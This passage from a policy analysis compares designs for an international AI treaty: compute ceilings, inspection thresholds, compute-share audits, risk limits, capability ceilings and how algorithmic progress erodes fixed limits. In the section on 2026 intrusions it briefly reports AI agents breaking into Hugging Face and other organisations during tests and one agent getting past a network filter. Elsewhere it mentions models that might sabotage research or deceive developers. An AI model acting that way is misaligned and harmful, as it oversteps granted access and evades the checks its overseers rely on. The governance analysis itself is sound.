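A high ceiling also provides less protection. Aguirre accepts that a compute limit, "unless it is quite low", probably won't prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society or cause acute harm. His plan therefore relies heavily on other measures. Developers would be strictly liable for harm from systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, and they would need official approval of a safety plan before training one. A treaty that copied only the 10^27 ceiling would leave out most of what he proposes for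 dangers from systems below it. In the earlier inequality, raising the ceiling reduces both the lost benefit B and Δp, the amount by which the agreement lowers the risk.

A ceiling would also require states to give up every later step in scaling, not only the next one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP possible by 2030, after cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would limit developers to 1/200 of that compute. Companies and governments that expect large returns from such runs would regard this as a major sacrifice, even if all their current products stayed legal.

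### How long the room under 10^27 lasts

Grok 4 had already used up half of the allowance in July 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch has put the growth in compute for the largest runs at about fivefold a year. At that rate, the time needed to double is

t = ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 0.43 years

or about five months, so the largest run would have reached 10^27 FLOP in December 2025. With fourfold growth it would have taken six months. Both dates have passed, and without public totals for the closed models of 2026, governments can't assume that the largest run is still below the line.

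If some current models exceed 10^27 FLOP, Aguirre's rule would require companies to switch them off, probably including some of their best, which he was trying to avoid. His limit applies to the computation behind any output, and the prohibited tier in his *Appendixes* covers deployment as well as training. The counting rule makes models more likely to exceed the limit, because when a model is trained on another model's outputs, the other model's training compute is added to its total. Governments could exempt existing models, as MIRI's draft does, or set a higher limit.

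A higher ceiling wouldn't help for long. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run would reach a ceiling ten times higher only about 17 months later. Aguirre notes that the EU AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force, and an agreement between rivals could easily take as long. In that time, the compute used in the largest run would grow about 280-fold. A ceiling set at twice the frontier when talks began would be about 140 times below the frontier when they ended, so the parties would be negotiating over a deep cut rather than a halt.

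The *Appendixes* address this by starting with a pause. The US government would ask every company that does business in the United States or uses American-made chips to stop new training runs that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. It would then press other countries to do the same, and indicate that it might lift the pause if they refused. If the pause began early enough, it would preserve the room under the ceiling during the talks. However, the US government would have to restrain its own companies before China had agreed to anything.

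### Lines that trigger oversight

Governments could instead allow training runs above the line but inspect them. Scholefield and colleagues propose this in their Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. They don't specify a threshold. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise it and decide how developers count compute. Above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would evaluate each model at intervals during training, and auditors would examine the developer's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the states concerned would have to ensure that development paused.

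The effect of this treaty depends on what happens when a test is inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, but they provide for a pause if the institutes determine that it does. For now, many models may fall between those two findings because nobody has shown them to be either safe or dangerous. The review itself reports that researchers consider evaluation an immature science, and it quotes the British institute's view that tests can't certify a system as safe. The treaty could be almost as strict as a ban if training had to stop in every doubtful case, but it might amount to little more than compulsory testing if training could continue.

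The writers Scholefield and colleagues review disagree about this burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will need persuasive evidence of danger before they intervene. He points out that failing a test for a dangerous ability is good evidence that a model is safe in that respect, but passing doesn't prove that it is dangerous, because a model may answer biology questions correctly and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. He recommends tests whose results would be hard to dismiss, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts with AI could make a bioweapon.

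Governments would also have to trust one another's judgement. Scholefield and colleagues report that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own countries. China would then have to rely on an American institute's verdict on an American model, and vice versa. Under a ceiling, each would need to check only how much compute the other had used, which is also difficult but doesn't require them to agree on how dangerous a model is.

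Belfield would enforce oversight by controlling the supply of chips. He proposes an international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to set safety standards and monitor compliance. A companion Secure Chips Agreement, which he calls a non-proliferation treaty for AI, would bar members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to states the agency hadn't found compliant. Stockpiling wouldn't help a state evade the rule for long, because each generation of chips soon becomes outdated. The scheme focuses on training runs larger than any yet carried out, a level Belfield put at 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Developers would notify their governments of such runs and might later need a risk assessment or prior approval.

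Belfield's proposed agency would promote frontier AI as well as make it safer, so its threshold is meant to rise and continue to catch only a few of the largest runs. Miotti's thresholds are meant to fall. The two approaches differ because Belfield is concerned with models that go beyond what anyone has tested, while Miotti is concerned with a level of danger that developers can reach with less and less compute. A rising threshold keeps the regulatory burden small, but it would eventually exempt new models as capable as those that once needed inspection. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP was dangerous, an equally capable successor trained with 10^25 FLOP would still be dangerous.

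The Conditional AI Safety Treaty asks states to give up secrecy and some control instead of the whole class of models a ban would prohibit. They would have to open their largest projects to evaluators and accept that a bad result could halt a project after they had paid for much of it. Belfield's scheme would let compliant states train models of any size if regulators found the risks acceptable. Chip-producing states would lose sales to countries that stayed outside, and countries that import chips would have to accept the agency's standards or do without the best hardware. He acknowledges that the scheme could encourage smuggling and seem as unequal as the nuclear treaty he models it on.

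The two schemes also differ over who has to join. Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely. China would then lose only the chips that export controls already deny it, and it could train, without inspection, whatever its own hardware allowed.

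## The case for forbidding something other than training compute

The proposals for higher ceilings and for inspection both use the size of a training run to pick out the models that need attention. Critics think size is too poor a guide to danger. If they are right, neither raising the line from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP nor replacing the ban with inspections would fix the problem. In 2026 several groups proposed limits on something else, such as how a company divides its computing or how capable a model may be.

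### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, makes a detailed case against relying on compute in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She discusses the trigger thresholds in the EU AI Act and the 2023 US executive order, and concludes that they will probably fail to reduce risk because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly.

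Part of her evidence is that large models often do worse than small ones. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model from the United Arab Emirates, which Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat. She is comparing parameters, though, while a compute threshold counts operations. Falcon had about 22 times as many parameters, but Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with Falcon's 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about five times Llama's 7.2 × 10^23. Even so, MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have forbidden Falcon and allowed the better model, subject to approval.

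In a newer example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.5. Earlier whole-number generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Epoch treats GPT-5 as an exception and expects OpenAI to return to larger runs.

Hooker's other main argument is that dangerous capabilities are hard to predict from compute. Even if capability rose steadily with compute on average, a regulator would still need to know roughly where a particular danger begins. Researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models, because each data point requires training another one. Some abilities follow the fitted curves, as code generation has across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but others improve erratically. Forecasts are also least reliable far beyond the existing data, which is where policymakers most want them. Hooker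 therefore asks governments to specify which risks worry them and over what range of compute. She also points out that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.

Supporters of thresholds can defend a weaker claim than the one Hooker attacks. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) argues that more capable models could cause extreme harm and are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet seen. A threshold is useful if most of those models are among the largest. GPT-5 is a better counterexample to this claim than Falcon, which was never among the most capable models of its day.

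Hooker and MIRI also draw opposite conclusions from the same uncertainty about how much compute is dangerous. Hooker wants scientific support before governments set a threshold, while MIRI wants a low threshold because that support may come too late. They disagree mostly about the harm a mistake would do, which for Hooker is auditing the wrong models under a reporting rule and for MIRI is human extinction. Hooker shows that a threshold of 10^24 FLOP has no firm scientific basis, which MIRI concedes, but she doesn't show that having no threshold would be safer than having a badly placed one.

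Hooker's own proposal would be hard to turn into a ban. She would audit roughly the top 5 to 10 per cent of models each year, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures, such as tests for a specific risk. Her precedent is the EU's poverty line, which is 60 per cent of median income, so it rises with incomes. A percentile suits auditing because it gives inspectors a steady amount of work, but a percentile ban would outlaw the highest-ranked models every year, however harmless they were. A developer also couldn't know whether its model was in the top tenth until its competitors had finished theirs.

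Heim and Koessler call the argument over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", because regulators can use both. That is a good answer for a reporting rule, but not for a ceiling, because a ceiling prevents the forbidden models from being trained, so regulators can't test their capabilities.

### Where size and danger come apart

A compute limit can miss small specialised models. Models of proteins and DNA typically need far less compute than language models. The 2023 US executive order set a separate reporting threshold for them of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. Under MIRI's limits, a run of that size would be lawful if approved.

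In September 2025 a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using two genome models, each with 7 billion parameters, to design complete bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. By the 6ND rule, neither model took much more than 10^23 FLOP to train. The phages posed no threat to people, and the developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. But a model that could do the same for human viruses wouldn't obviously need more compute.

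The evidence that existing biology models are dangerous is weaker. Hooker reports that one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded the order's biology threshold about sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models, and she suggests that the government may have set the threshold too low. Her example supports a different complaint, that a compute limit also restricts models that pose no additional risk.

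Multilingual models raise the same problem. Each added language takes up some of a model's capacity, so a developer needs more compute to maintain the same quality in every language. A ceiling would restrict a developer serving a hundred languages more than one serving only English, although there is no evidence that the extra languages make a model more dangerous.

A treaty could set different limits for different kinds of model, but it would then have to define the kinds. The US order applied its lower threshold to models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker points out that a developer could avoid that threshold by keeping biological data to less than half of the training data. Galactica-120B, a science model that Meta released in 2022, could work with biological sequences although they made up less than half of its training data.

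Developers can also transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one through distillation, which trains the small model on the large model's outputs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the ways to stay below a compute threshold without giving up much capability. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that a threshold encourages developers to use less compute, since doing so lets them avoid scrutiny. A ceiling would strengthen this incentive, because using compute more efficiently would be the only lawful way to train a better model.

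### Computing that goes to experiments

The training runs that produce finished models use a minority of an AI company's research computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs for released models made up 9.6 per cent of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, which is also Chinese. The rest went to work such as smaller experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

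These are shares of spending, not of FLOP, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations because experiments often leave chips idle between jobs. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one family of video models, without which it falls to 12.2 per cent. For OpenAI, Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, and assumed that the company spreads its research costs over two years. If the period were three years, total spending would be about $6 billion instead of $5 billion, and the share would fall to 8 per cent. None of these corrections seems likely to make final runs the main expense.

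This matters for a ceiling because companies use experiments to find out which methods work. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute other than final training runs. At MIRI's figure of roughly a million dollars per 10^24 FLOP, that would pay for about 4,500 runs at the ceiling. A company that discovered better methods in those runs could use them in every later model. Denain and Wu note that competitors who learned what worked could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost.

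MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by restricting research and requiring approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. A treaty that adopted only the draft's ceiling would leave most of this experimentation legal. Some of it would no longer be useful, though, because companies do many small experiments to prepare for large runs that the treaty would forbid.

### The intrusions of 2026

Critics can also point to AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

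In these cases the companies were testing models they had already trained. If the MIRI agreement took effect tomorrow, its ban on new training runs wouldn't cover those models, and its exemption would let the companies keep using them. Hooker had warned in 2024 that a FLOP total describes a single model, while risk depends on the whole system, including its tools and the other agents it works with.

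But a ceiling adopted early enough would probably have prevented the intrusions. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish training totals, but they are unlikely to have trained their best models of 2026 with less than 10^24 FLOP. The incidents are better evidence against exempting existing models than against having a ceiling. MIRI based its exemption on the judgement, in August 2025, that existing models were safe enough to leave in use. The incidents weaken that judgement, although breaking into a company is far less serious than the catastrophe MIRI wants to prevent.

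A later exception to the pattern came in September, when an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during a training run. MIRI's separate limit on post-training might have applied to that run, depending on its size.

### Limiting the share of computing that goes to research

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) proposes several limits that don't depend on the size of a training run. The paper, by members of the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, came out in August, shortly after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. Lifland and colleagues worked out their proposals in about a week and call them tentative.

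They wrote the proposals for US law but want international rules to follow as early as possible. They expect American limits to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

Their simplest proposal is to pause improvements to the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally, until the government has rules under which training could resume. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run models for outside customers.

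The next step would be to set minimum shares. A company might have to use at least 70 per cent of its computing for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety work, leaving no more than 5 per cent for everything else, including training more capable models. Auditors would check that the company had published the code and results from its safety work, with limited exceptions, so they wouldn't have to decide whether each project was really about safety. A company that secretly used its safety share to improve capabilities would thus give the improvements to its competitors, although foreign competitors would get them too.

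Minimum shares limit the pace of research rather than the size of a model. If a company has computing power equal to a million H100s, five per cent of it equals 50,000 chips. At a third of their rated 16-bit speed, those chips would perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, which is as much as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and about 500 times MIRI's ceiling. A company could also buy more chips and keep the same percentages. Lifland and colleagues would have the government measure capabilities, for instance with an index that combines many benchmarks, and adjust the required shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

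The rule also assumes that AI developers have outside customers. That is reasonable for American companies, but an international agreement would have to cover military laboratories too. A government could count one of its own ministries as the customer, or claim that a laboratory without customers needed an exemption.

### How auditors would sort the work

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) explains how a company could account for its computing. The company would record the chip-hours used by every job and, depending on the type of work, the model, data or code involved. It would then convert the different chips into a common unit, divide the work into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. The company would also describe a random sample, perhaps 30 at a time, of the projects it claimed did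 not improve capabilities.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company without limits uses 66 per cent of its compute for capabilities research, including 2 percentage points for answering customers whose exchanges later become training data. With limits, capabilities research falls to 20 per cent and serving customers rises to 51 per cent. This would cut research compute by a factor of 3.3 if the company's total stayed the same. But if the total doubled every year, research compute would return to its original level in about 21 months.

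It is hard to decide which research improves capabilities. Dean and Larsen count any work that does so as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that they can't define the category precisely, but think they don't need to as long as companies can't make large capability gains with computing in the other categories. Many projects improve both. Training models on human feedback grew partly out of safety research, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Counting such work as capabilities research closes a loophole, but it gives companies a reason to cut some useful safety work.

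Dean and Larsen think their basic method wouldn't withstand serious attempts to cheat. A company might do research on computers outside the audit, or describe capabilities research as something else. They believe further measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If they mean 6 per cent of the company's total computing, a company that reported using 20 per cent for capabilities work might really be using 26, which would still be a large reduction from 66. The stricter split in *How to pace the US frontier* leaves only 5 per cent for capabilities work, so the same error would make it very hard to enforce.

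IFP, a Washington think tank, would limit research only under certain conditions. The government would first identify the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources to other uses, such as serving customers and developing new applications. The policy would have few downsides if the danger never appeared. However, someone would still have to identify the risky activities and notice in time that a company had crossed a threshold.

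### Delaying the use of new models in AI research

As an alternative to minimum shares, Lifland and colleagues suggest limiting which models companies can use in their own research. A company could use a model for AI research only after some months, perhaps nine, had passed since the model finished training. It could still train models of any size and sell them immediately.

Lifland and colleagues want to delay a developer's use of its new models to slow a feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. If a new model enabled its developer to build a successor in three months, a nine-month delay in using it could extend that to a year. The developer would have to use older models in the meantime, and they might be good enough to build the successor in less than a year. Lifland and colleagues also want to postpone when a model could sabotage research and shape its successor to serve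 its own aims.

This rule is attractive because it would hardly affect customers, and would affect companies little until models became good at AI research. But inspectors would need to know what employees were using each model for. An engineer who asks a new model to fix a data-processing program may be doing AI research or improving the billing system. Dean and Larsen think the records in their scheme could help auditors check.

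The nine months also need a clear starting date. Companies often train existing models further, and a developer might claim that a heavily retrained model was still the old one. But if any further training restarted the nine months, a small safety correction could put a model out of use for that long. A treaty would have to define how much retraining makes a new model, much as MIRI's draft has to define how much post-training is too much.

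### Limiting the assessed risk

Lifland and colleagues think that the ideal rule would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate how much danger each company was creating, and the government would set a maximum. Their example is an existential risk of less than 1 per cent a month. That may sound strict, but a company that stayed just under the limit for a year would create a total risk of

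1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11.4%

The figure is only an illustration, and few governments would knowingly accept it. But it shows that a treaty would have to specify the period the limit covers and whether the limit applies to each company or to all of them together.

A risk limit would reward companies for making their models safer. Suppose researchers found a much safer training method that needed ten times as much compute to reach the same capability. Companies under a risk limit would have a reason to use it. Under a compute ceiling, switching to it would restrict capability as much as lowering the ceiling tenfold. A risk limit could also permit a very large model if its developer had strong evidence that it was safe, while a fixed ceiling would forbid the model regardless.

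Nobody can measure existential risk the way an inspector can count chips. Two honest assessors could examine the same model and give estimates that differed tenfold because they disagreed about how likely it was to deceive its developer or how well the developer's precautions would work. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that a risk limit is subjective and therefore more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. The problem would be worse between rival governments, because each would want low estimates for its own companies and high ones for the other side's, and could defend either as expert judgement.

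### A capability ceiling that rises

The most ambitious alternative is Plan A, the agreement described in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this detailed scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and then delay its development until 2040. The group presents the agreement as a recommendation, not a forecast. Companies would have to publish all their AI research, and dozens of them around the world could catch up with the leaders.

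In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains that the agreement would use a capability ceiling. Existing companies would train models in data centres that both countries could inspect, and the two governments would raise the ceiling together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at models about as able as the most brilliant people. Researchers would spend several years using those models, under close guard, to work out how to make more capable systems safe.

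Alexander gives three reasons for letting capability rise instead of stopping it indefinitely. Agreements collapse, and he cites the expiry of New START in 2026 and the short life of the Iran nuclear deal. Some chips would probably stay hidden, and a secret project might eventually succeed with them. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous models cheaper to train, until inspectors could no longer find everyone able to train one. The plan therefore tries to use the time when an agreement is likely to hold.

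These are good objections to a ceiling that stays at 10^24 for decades, but their strength depends on how long an agreement can last and how much safety researchers would gain from more capable models. If governments could maintain a halt for fifty years, or if models near the permitted level were already too dangerous to use, it would be better to stop at a lower level. The AI Futures Project accepts that a longer halt would be better under some of these assumptions.

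Unlike MIRI's draft, the Plan A scenario has governments try to make most progress come from larger training runs rather than better algorithms. They can see and limit a large data centre, but can't easily take back an idea once people know it. A compute ceiling would stop progress through larger runs and leave better algorithms as the main way to advance, so it would depend more heavily on a research ban. One weakness of Plan A is that anyone with hidden chips could use the published research.

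The two governments would also need to measure capability well enough to know when a model had reached the ceiling. They could test the model at intervals during training, but it might pass the ceiling between tests or do worse on a test than in real use. Smaller steps and more frequent tests would reduce the risk. The governments would still need to agree on which tests to use and what score to allow.

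### Banning superintelligence by name

A treaty could forbid superintelligence itself and leave every less capable model lawful. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Such a ban would avoid outlawing harmless large models and would apply at any level of compute, as would the similar clause in Miotti's treaty text.

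The statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. That may be clear enough for a political declaration, but governments could not apply it, or MIRI's definition, to a planned training run. A developer could also claim that its finished model still fell short on a few tasks, so the treaty would have to specify how many exceptions "essentially all" allows.

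MIRI's draft avoids this problem by presuming that an unauthorised training run above 10^24 FLOP is an attempt to build superintelligence. The critics' examples suggest that this presumption will often be wrong. But without a presumption of this kind, inspectors would have little to enforce under a ban on superintelligence until somebody was close to building it.

### What each rule would require

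| Rule | What it forbids | When others learn of a breach | Whom they must trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training-compute ceiling | Training above a fixed total, such as 10^24 FLOP | Before training, if the developer declares its plans; otherwise when inspectors find the computing | Inspectors who count chips, hours and operations |
| Minimum compute shares (Lifland and colleagues) | Using less than, for example, 70 per cent for outside customers or 25 per cent for published safety work | After an audit of the period | Auditors inside the company |
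| Compute reallocation (Dean and Larsen) | Capabilities research above an agreed share, 20 per cent in the example | After a disclosure, perhaps every two weeks | Auditors, and the people who sort research by purpose |
| Delay of about nine months | Using a newer model for AI research | When auditors find the use in company records | Auditors who can see how employees use models |
| Risk limit | Creating more than an agreed level of assessed risk | When assessors report, possibly before training | The assessors and whoever appoints them |
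| Plan A | Exceeding a capability level that both governments raise together | When tests show that a model has passed the level | Testers, and inspectors in both countries |
| Ban on superintelligence | Building any system that meets the definition | After training, or when tests during training show it | Whoever applies the definition |

The alternatives to a compute ceiling are closer to what people fear, but most of them require foreign auditors to see more of a company's work, or governments to accept more judgements from people they don't control.

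Most of the alternatives wouldn't have prevented the July intrusion at Hugging Face either. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, which a company could do within its compute shares. A rule about AI research wouldn't obviously cover such a test, and a ban on superintelligence wouldn't have helped because the agents didn't need to be superintelligent to break in. A capability ceiling would have helped only if governments had set it below those models' capabilities. A risk limit could have stopped the test if the assessors had foreseen that the agents might get out.

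## Whether a fixed number keeps its meaning as algorithms improve

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP limits how much arithmetic a developer may use. It doesn't limit how good the resulting model is, because developers keep finding methods and data that get more out of the same arithmetic. Effective compute corrects for this by converting a run into the compute it would have taken in an earlier base year:

effective compute = C × g^t

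A fixed ceiling limits raw training compute, so how long it keeps its meaning depends on how much algorithmic efficiency improves each year. Published estimates of that yearly improvement range from a factor of 1, which would mean no progress, to a factor of 60.

### How researchers estimate the yearly gain

MIRI relied on a gain of about 3x a year when it chose its thresholds. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) worked out that figure in *Algorithmic progress in language models* from about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a scaling law that predicts a model's loss L from its parameters N and its training tokens D:

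L = a / N^p + b / D^q

The letters a, b, p and q are constants. The researchers then let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed, and looked for the yearly growth rates that best explained the models' scores on two standard text-prediction tests. Because compute is about 6ND, the two gains multiply into a gain in compute. In their preferred fit, the compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months, so

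g = 2^(12/8.4) ≈ 2.7

The 95 per cent interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from 6.3x down to 1.8x a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range, 2 to 6x. The estimate covers only pre-training, and it is noisy because developers enlarged their models and improved their methods at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a wider measure of capability. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale and assumed that

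capability = k × ln C + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they needed models that differed in size but not in method, and they had enough data for only three families, all of them Meta's Llama models. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives

g = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it changes the answer a lot. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4x a year, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20x. With statistical error included, the range is 1x to 50x. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their figure also includes some gains from post-training, which benchmark scores reflect but the 2024 estimate excluded.

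Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a third method and got a still lower figure, about 3.5x a year. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time.

MIRI had already suspected a rate well above 3x a year. In December 2025, it estimated a rate of 16 to 60x a year for catching up with a capability that some model already has. Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier, because the later developer knows the result is possible, may know roughly how the first developer achieved it, and can sometimes train on the first model's outputs. Ho and colleagues (2025) excluded models trained that way (distilled models) from their data.

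GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 provide a rough check. DeepSeek-V3's sixfold saving in training compute over 21 months works out to 6^(12/21), or about 2.8x a year. This is also a case of catching up, and the rate is far below 16x. But it is only one well-known pair of models, and another model trained with less compute than GPT-4 may have matched it sooner, so the comparison is better evidence for a minimum rate than for a typical one.

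Under MIRI's draft, new models would start well below the exempt ones, so the catching-up rate may apply until a lawful run produces a model as good as the best existing one. After that, there would be no stronger model to copy, and the frontier estimates of 3 to 6x would be a better guide.

### What this does to a ceiling of 10^24

If the parties want to hold capability constant, they have to lower the ceiling as efficiency rises:

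ceiling = 10^24 / g^t

It reaches 10^22 FLOP after ln 100 / ln g years. The table gives this time for several values of g. The last column compares a ceiling that stays fixed with the estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4.

| Yearly gain g | Worth of a 10^24 run after two years (FLOP) | Years until a falling ceiling reaches 10^22 | Years until a 10^24 run matches one of 5 × 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
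| 1 | 10^24 | Never | Never |
| 3 | 9 × 10^24 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 60 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

If algorithmic efficiency improves 6x a year, the largest lawful training run after two years would be equivalent to a base-year run with nearly as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B's. At 60x a year, it would be equivalent to a base-year run with several times Grok 4's compute.

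Oversight in MIRI's draft begins at 10^22, so if the ceiling had to fall that far, the parties would need to start monitoring runs that nobody now has to report. Scher and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to hardware. If algorithms improved 3x a year, the smallest cluster that governments must register would shrink from 16 H100s to a single chip in about two and a half years. Eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would be wrong in any case.

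Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows about 1.3x a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, this cuts the cost of training a model to a given capability by a factor of about 3.9 each year. If training cost a million dollars today, matching that capability two years later would cost about $66,000.

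The evidence is against the table's assumption that efficiency improves at the same steady rate for runs of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which the gains depended heavily on scale. For small models, at the performance level a current design reaches with 10^15 FLOP, all the tested innovations together cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 7.9 compared with the LSTM, an older design. At the scale of 2023's large models the gains were far greater, and 72 per cent of them (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

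Ho and colleagues (2024) attribute a smaller share of the gains over nine years to the transformer, about 20 per cent. They still estimate that it cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress in one step. A ceiling might therefore keep most of its meaning for several years, then lose it within months when somebody publishes a design that brings a similar gain.

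The fall to 10^22 FLOP is also less certain than it looks in the table, because the savings depend on scale. A method that saves a lot of compute at 10^24 FLOP may save little in a run a hundred times smaller. Ho and colleagues (2024) warn that their work is not compelling evidence that developers can match the performance of very large models with extremely small ones. The early part of the decline is therefore more reliable than the later part.

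### Four ways to write the number

A fixed number is the simplest design. Inspectors count operations and don't have to measure efficiency, so the parties can argue only about the count. States can also plan years ahead. But as algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models with the same number of operations, so the limit becomes looser every year, at a rate nobody knows well.

The number could instead change when a technical body finds that it should, subject to American and Chinese vetoes, as under Article III of the MIRI draft. Tests on models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would show whether runs of a given size were producing better models than before. The governments could dispute whether an improvement was real, whether it mattered, and which side a lower number would hurt. Article III also has no rule for runs that began lawfully under the old number.

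The thirty days of an emergency change are long enough to stop a particular run but short compared with the drift. At 3x a year, efficiency improves by about 10 per cent in a month. The larger weakness is that if the governments can't agree, the old number stays and its effective value keeps rising. The EU AI Act has a similar gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the Act allows officials to update its 10^25 trigger but contains no formula for doing so.

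The treaty could instead use a formula that divides the ceiling each year by the measured gain in efficiency, g. The cut would then happen by default, and no party could block it by refusing to vote. But any uncertainty in g would carry over to the ceiling. Suppose the parties adopted the method of Ho and colleagues (2025). If they estimated k from the Llama 2 family, the ceiling after two years would be about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If they used Llama 3.1, the ceiling would be 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the point where oversight now starts. The choice of model family, a technical matter that few diplomats could follow, would change the limit by a factor of about 25.

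Algorithmic progress would probably get harder to measure after the treaty took effect. The method requires families of models trained at several sizes with the same recipe, and the treaty would forbid new large ones. The technical body could train its own small families each year and record how much compute they needed to reach a fixed score, but gains at small scale might not match gains near the ceiling. Developers would also have a reason to hide better methods, because revealing them would lower everyone's limit.

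The parties would also have to choose which level of capability to hold constant. MIRI wants a ceiling meant to prevent superintelligence, which it distinguishes from one meant to stop any advance beyond today's best models. The stricter ceiling might appeal to someone worried about jobs. Someone who shared MIRI's aim but not its caution could let lawful models improve for a while before the formula began to constrain them.

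A fixed schedule would avoid the need to measure algorithmic progress every year. The ceiling might fall to a third of its previous level each year unless both governments agreed to hold it, so a deadlock would tighten the rule. Each state would know the whole series of limits when it signed. If algorithms actually improved sixfold a year, the effective ceiling would still double annually, but without the schedule it would grow sixfold. If research stopped, the schedule would restrict harmless work for no benefit, so the parties would need the power to suspend it. This seems a better compromise than a formula that recalculates g every year, at least while estimates of g differ so widely.

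The fourth design sets the line relative to the largest current runs. If those runs keep growing about 5x a year, a line at one tenth of the largest would rise just as fast, and its effective value would rise 15x a year if g is 3 or 30x if g is 6. That can suit a law that selects a few developers for inspection, which is how Belfield would use it. It doesn't work as a ceiling, because if nobody may exceed the largest existing run, the largest run stops growing and the line becomes a fixed number. A moving line also depends, like Hooker's percentile, on how much compute rivals have used, and companies often keep those totals secret.

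| Design | Who measures | What the parties can dispute | What simplicity they lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
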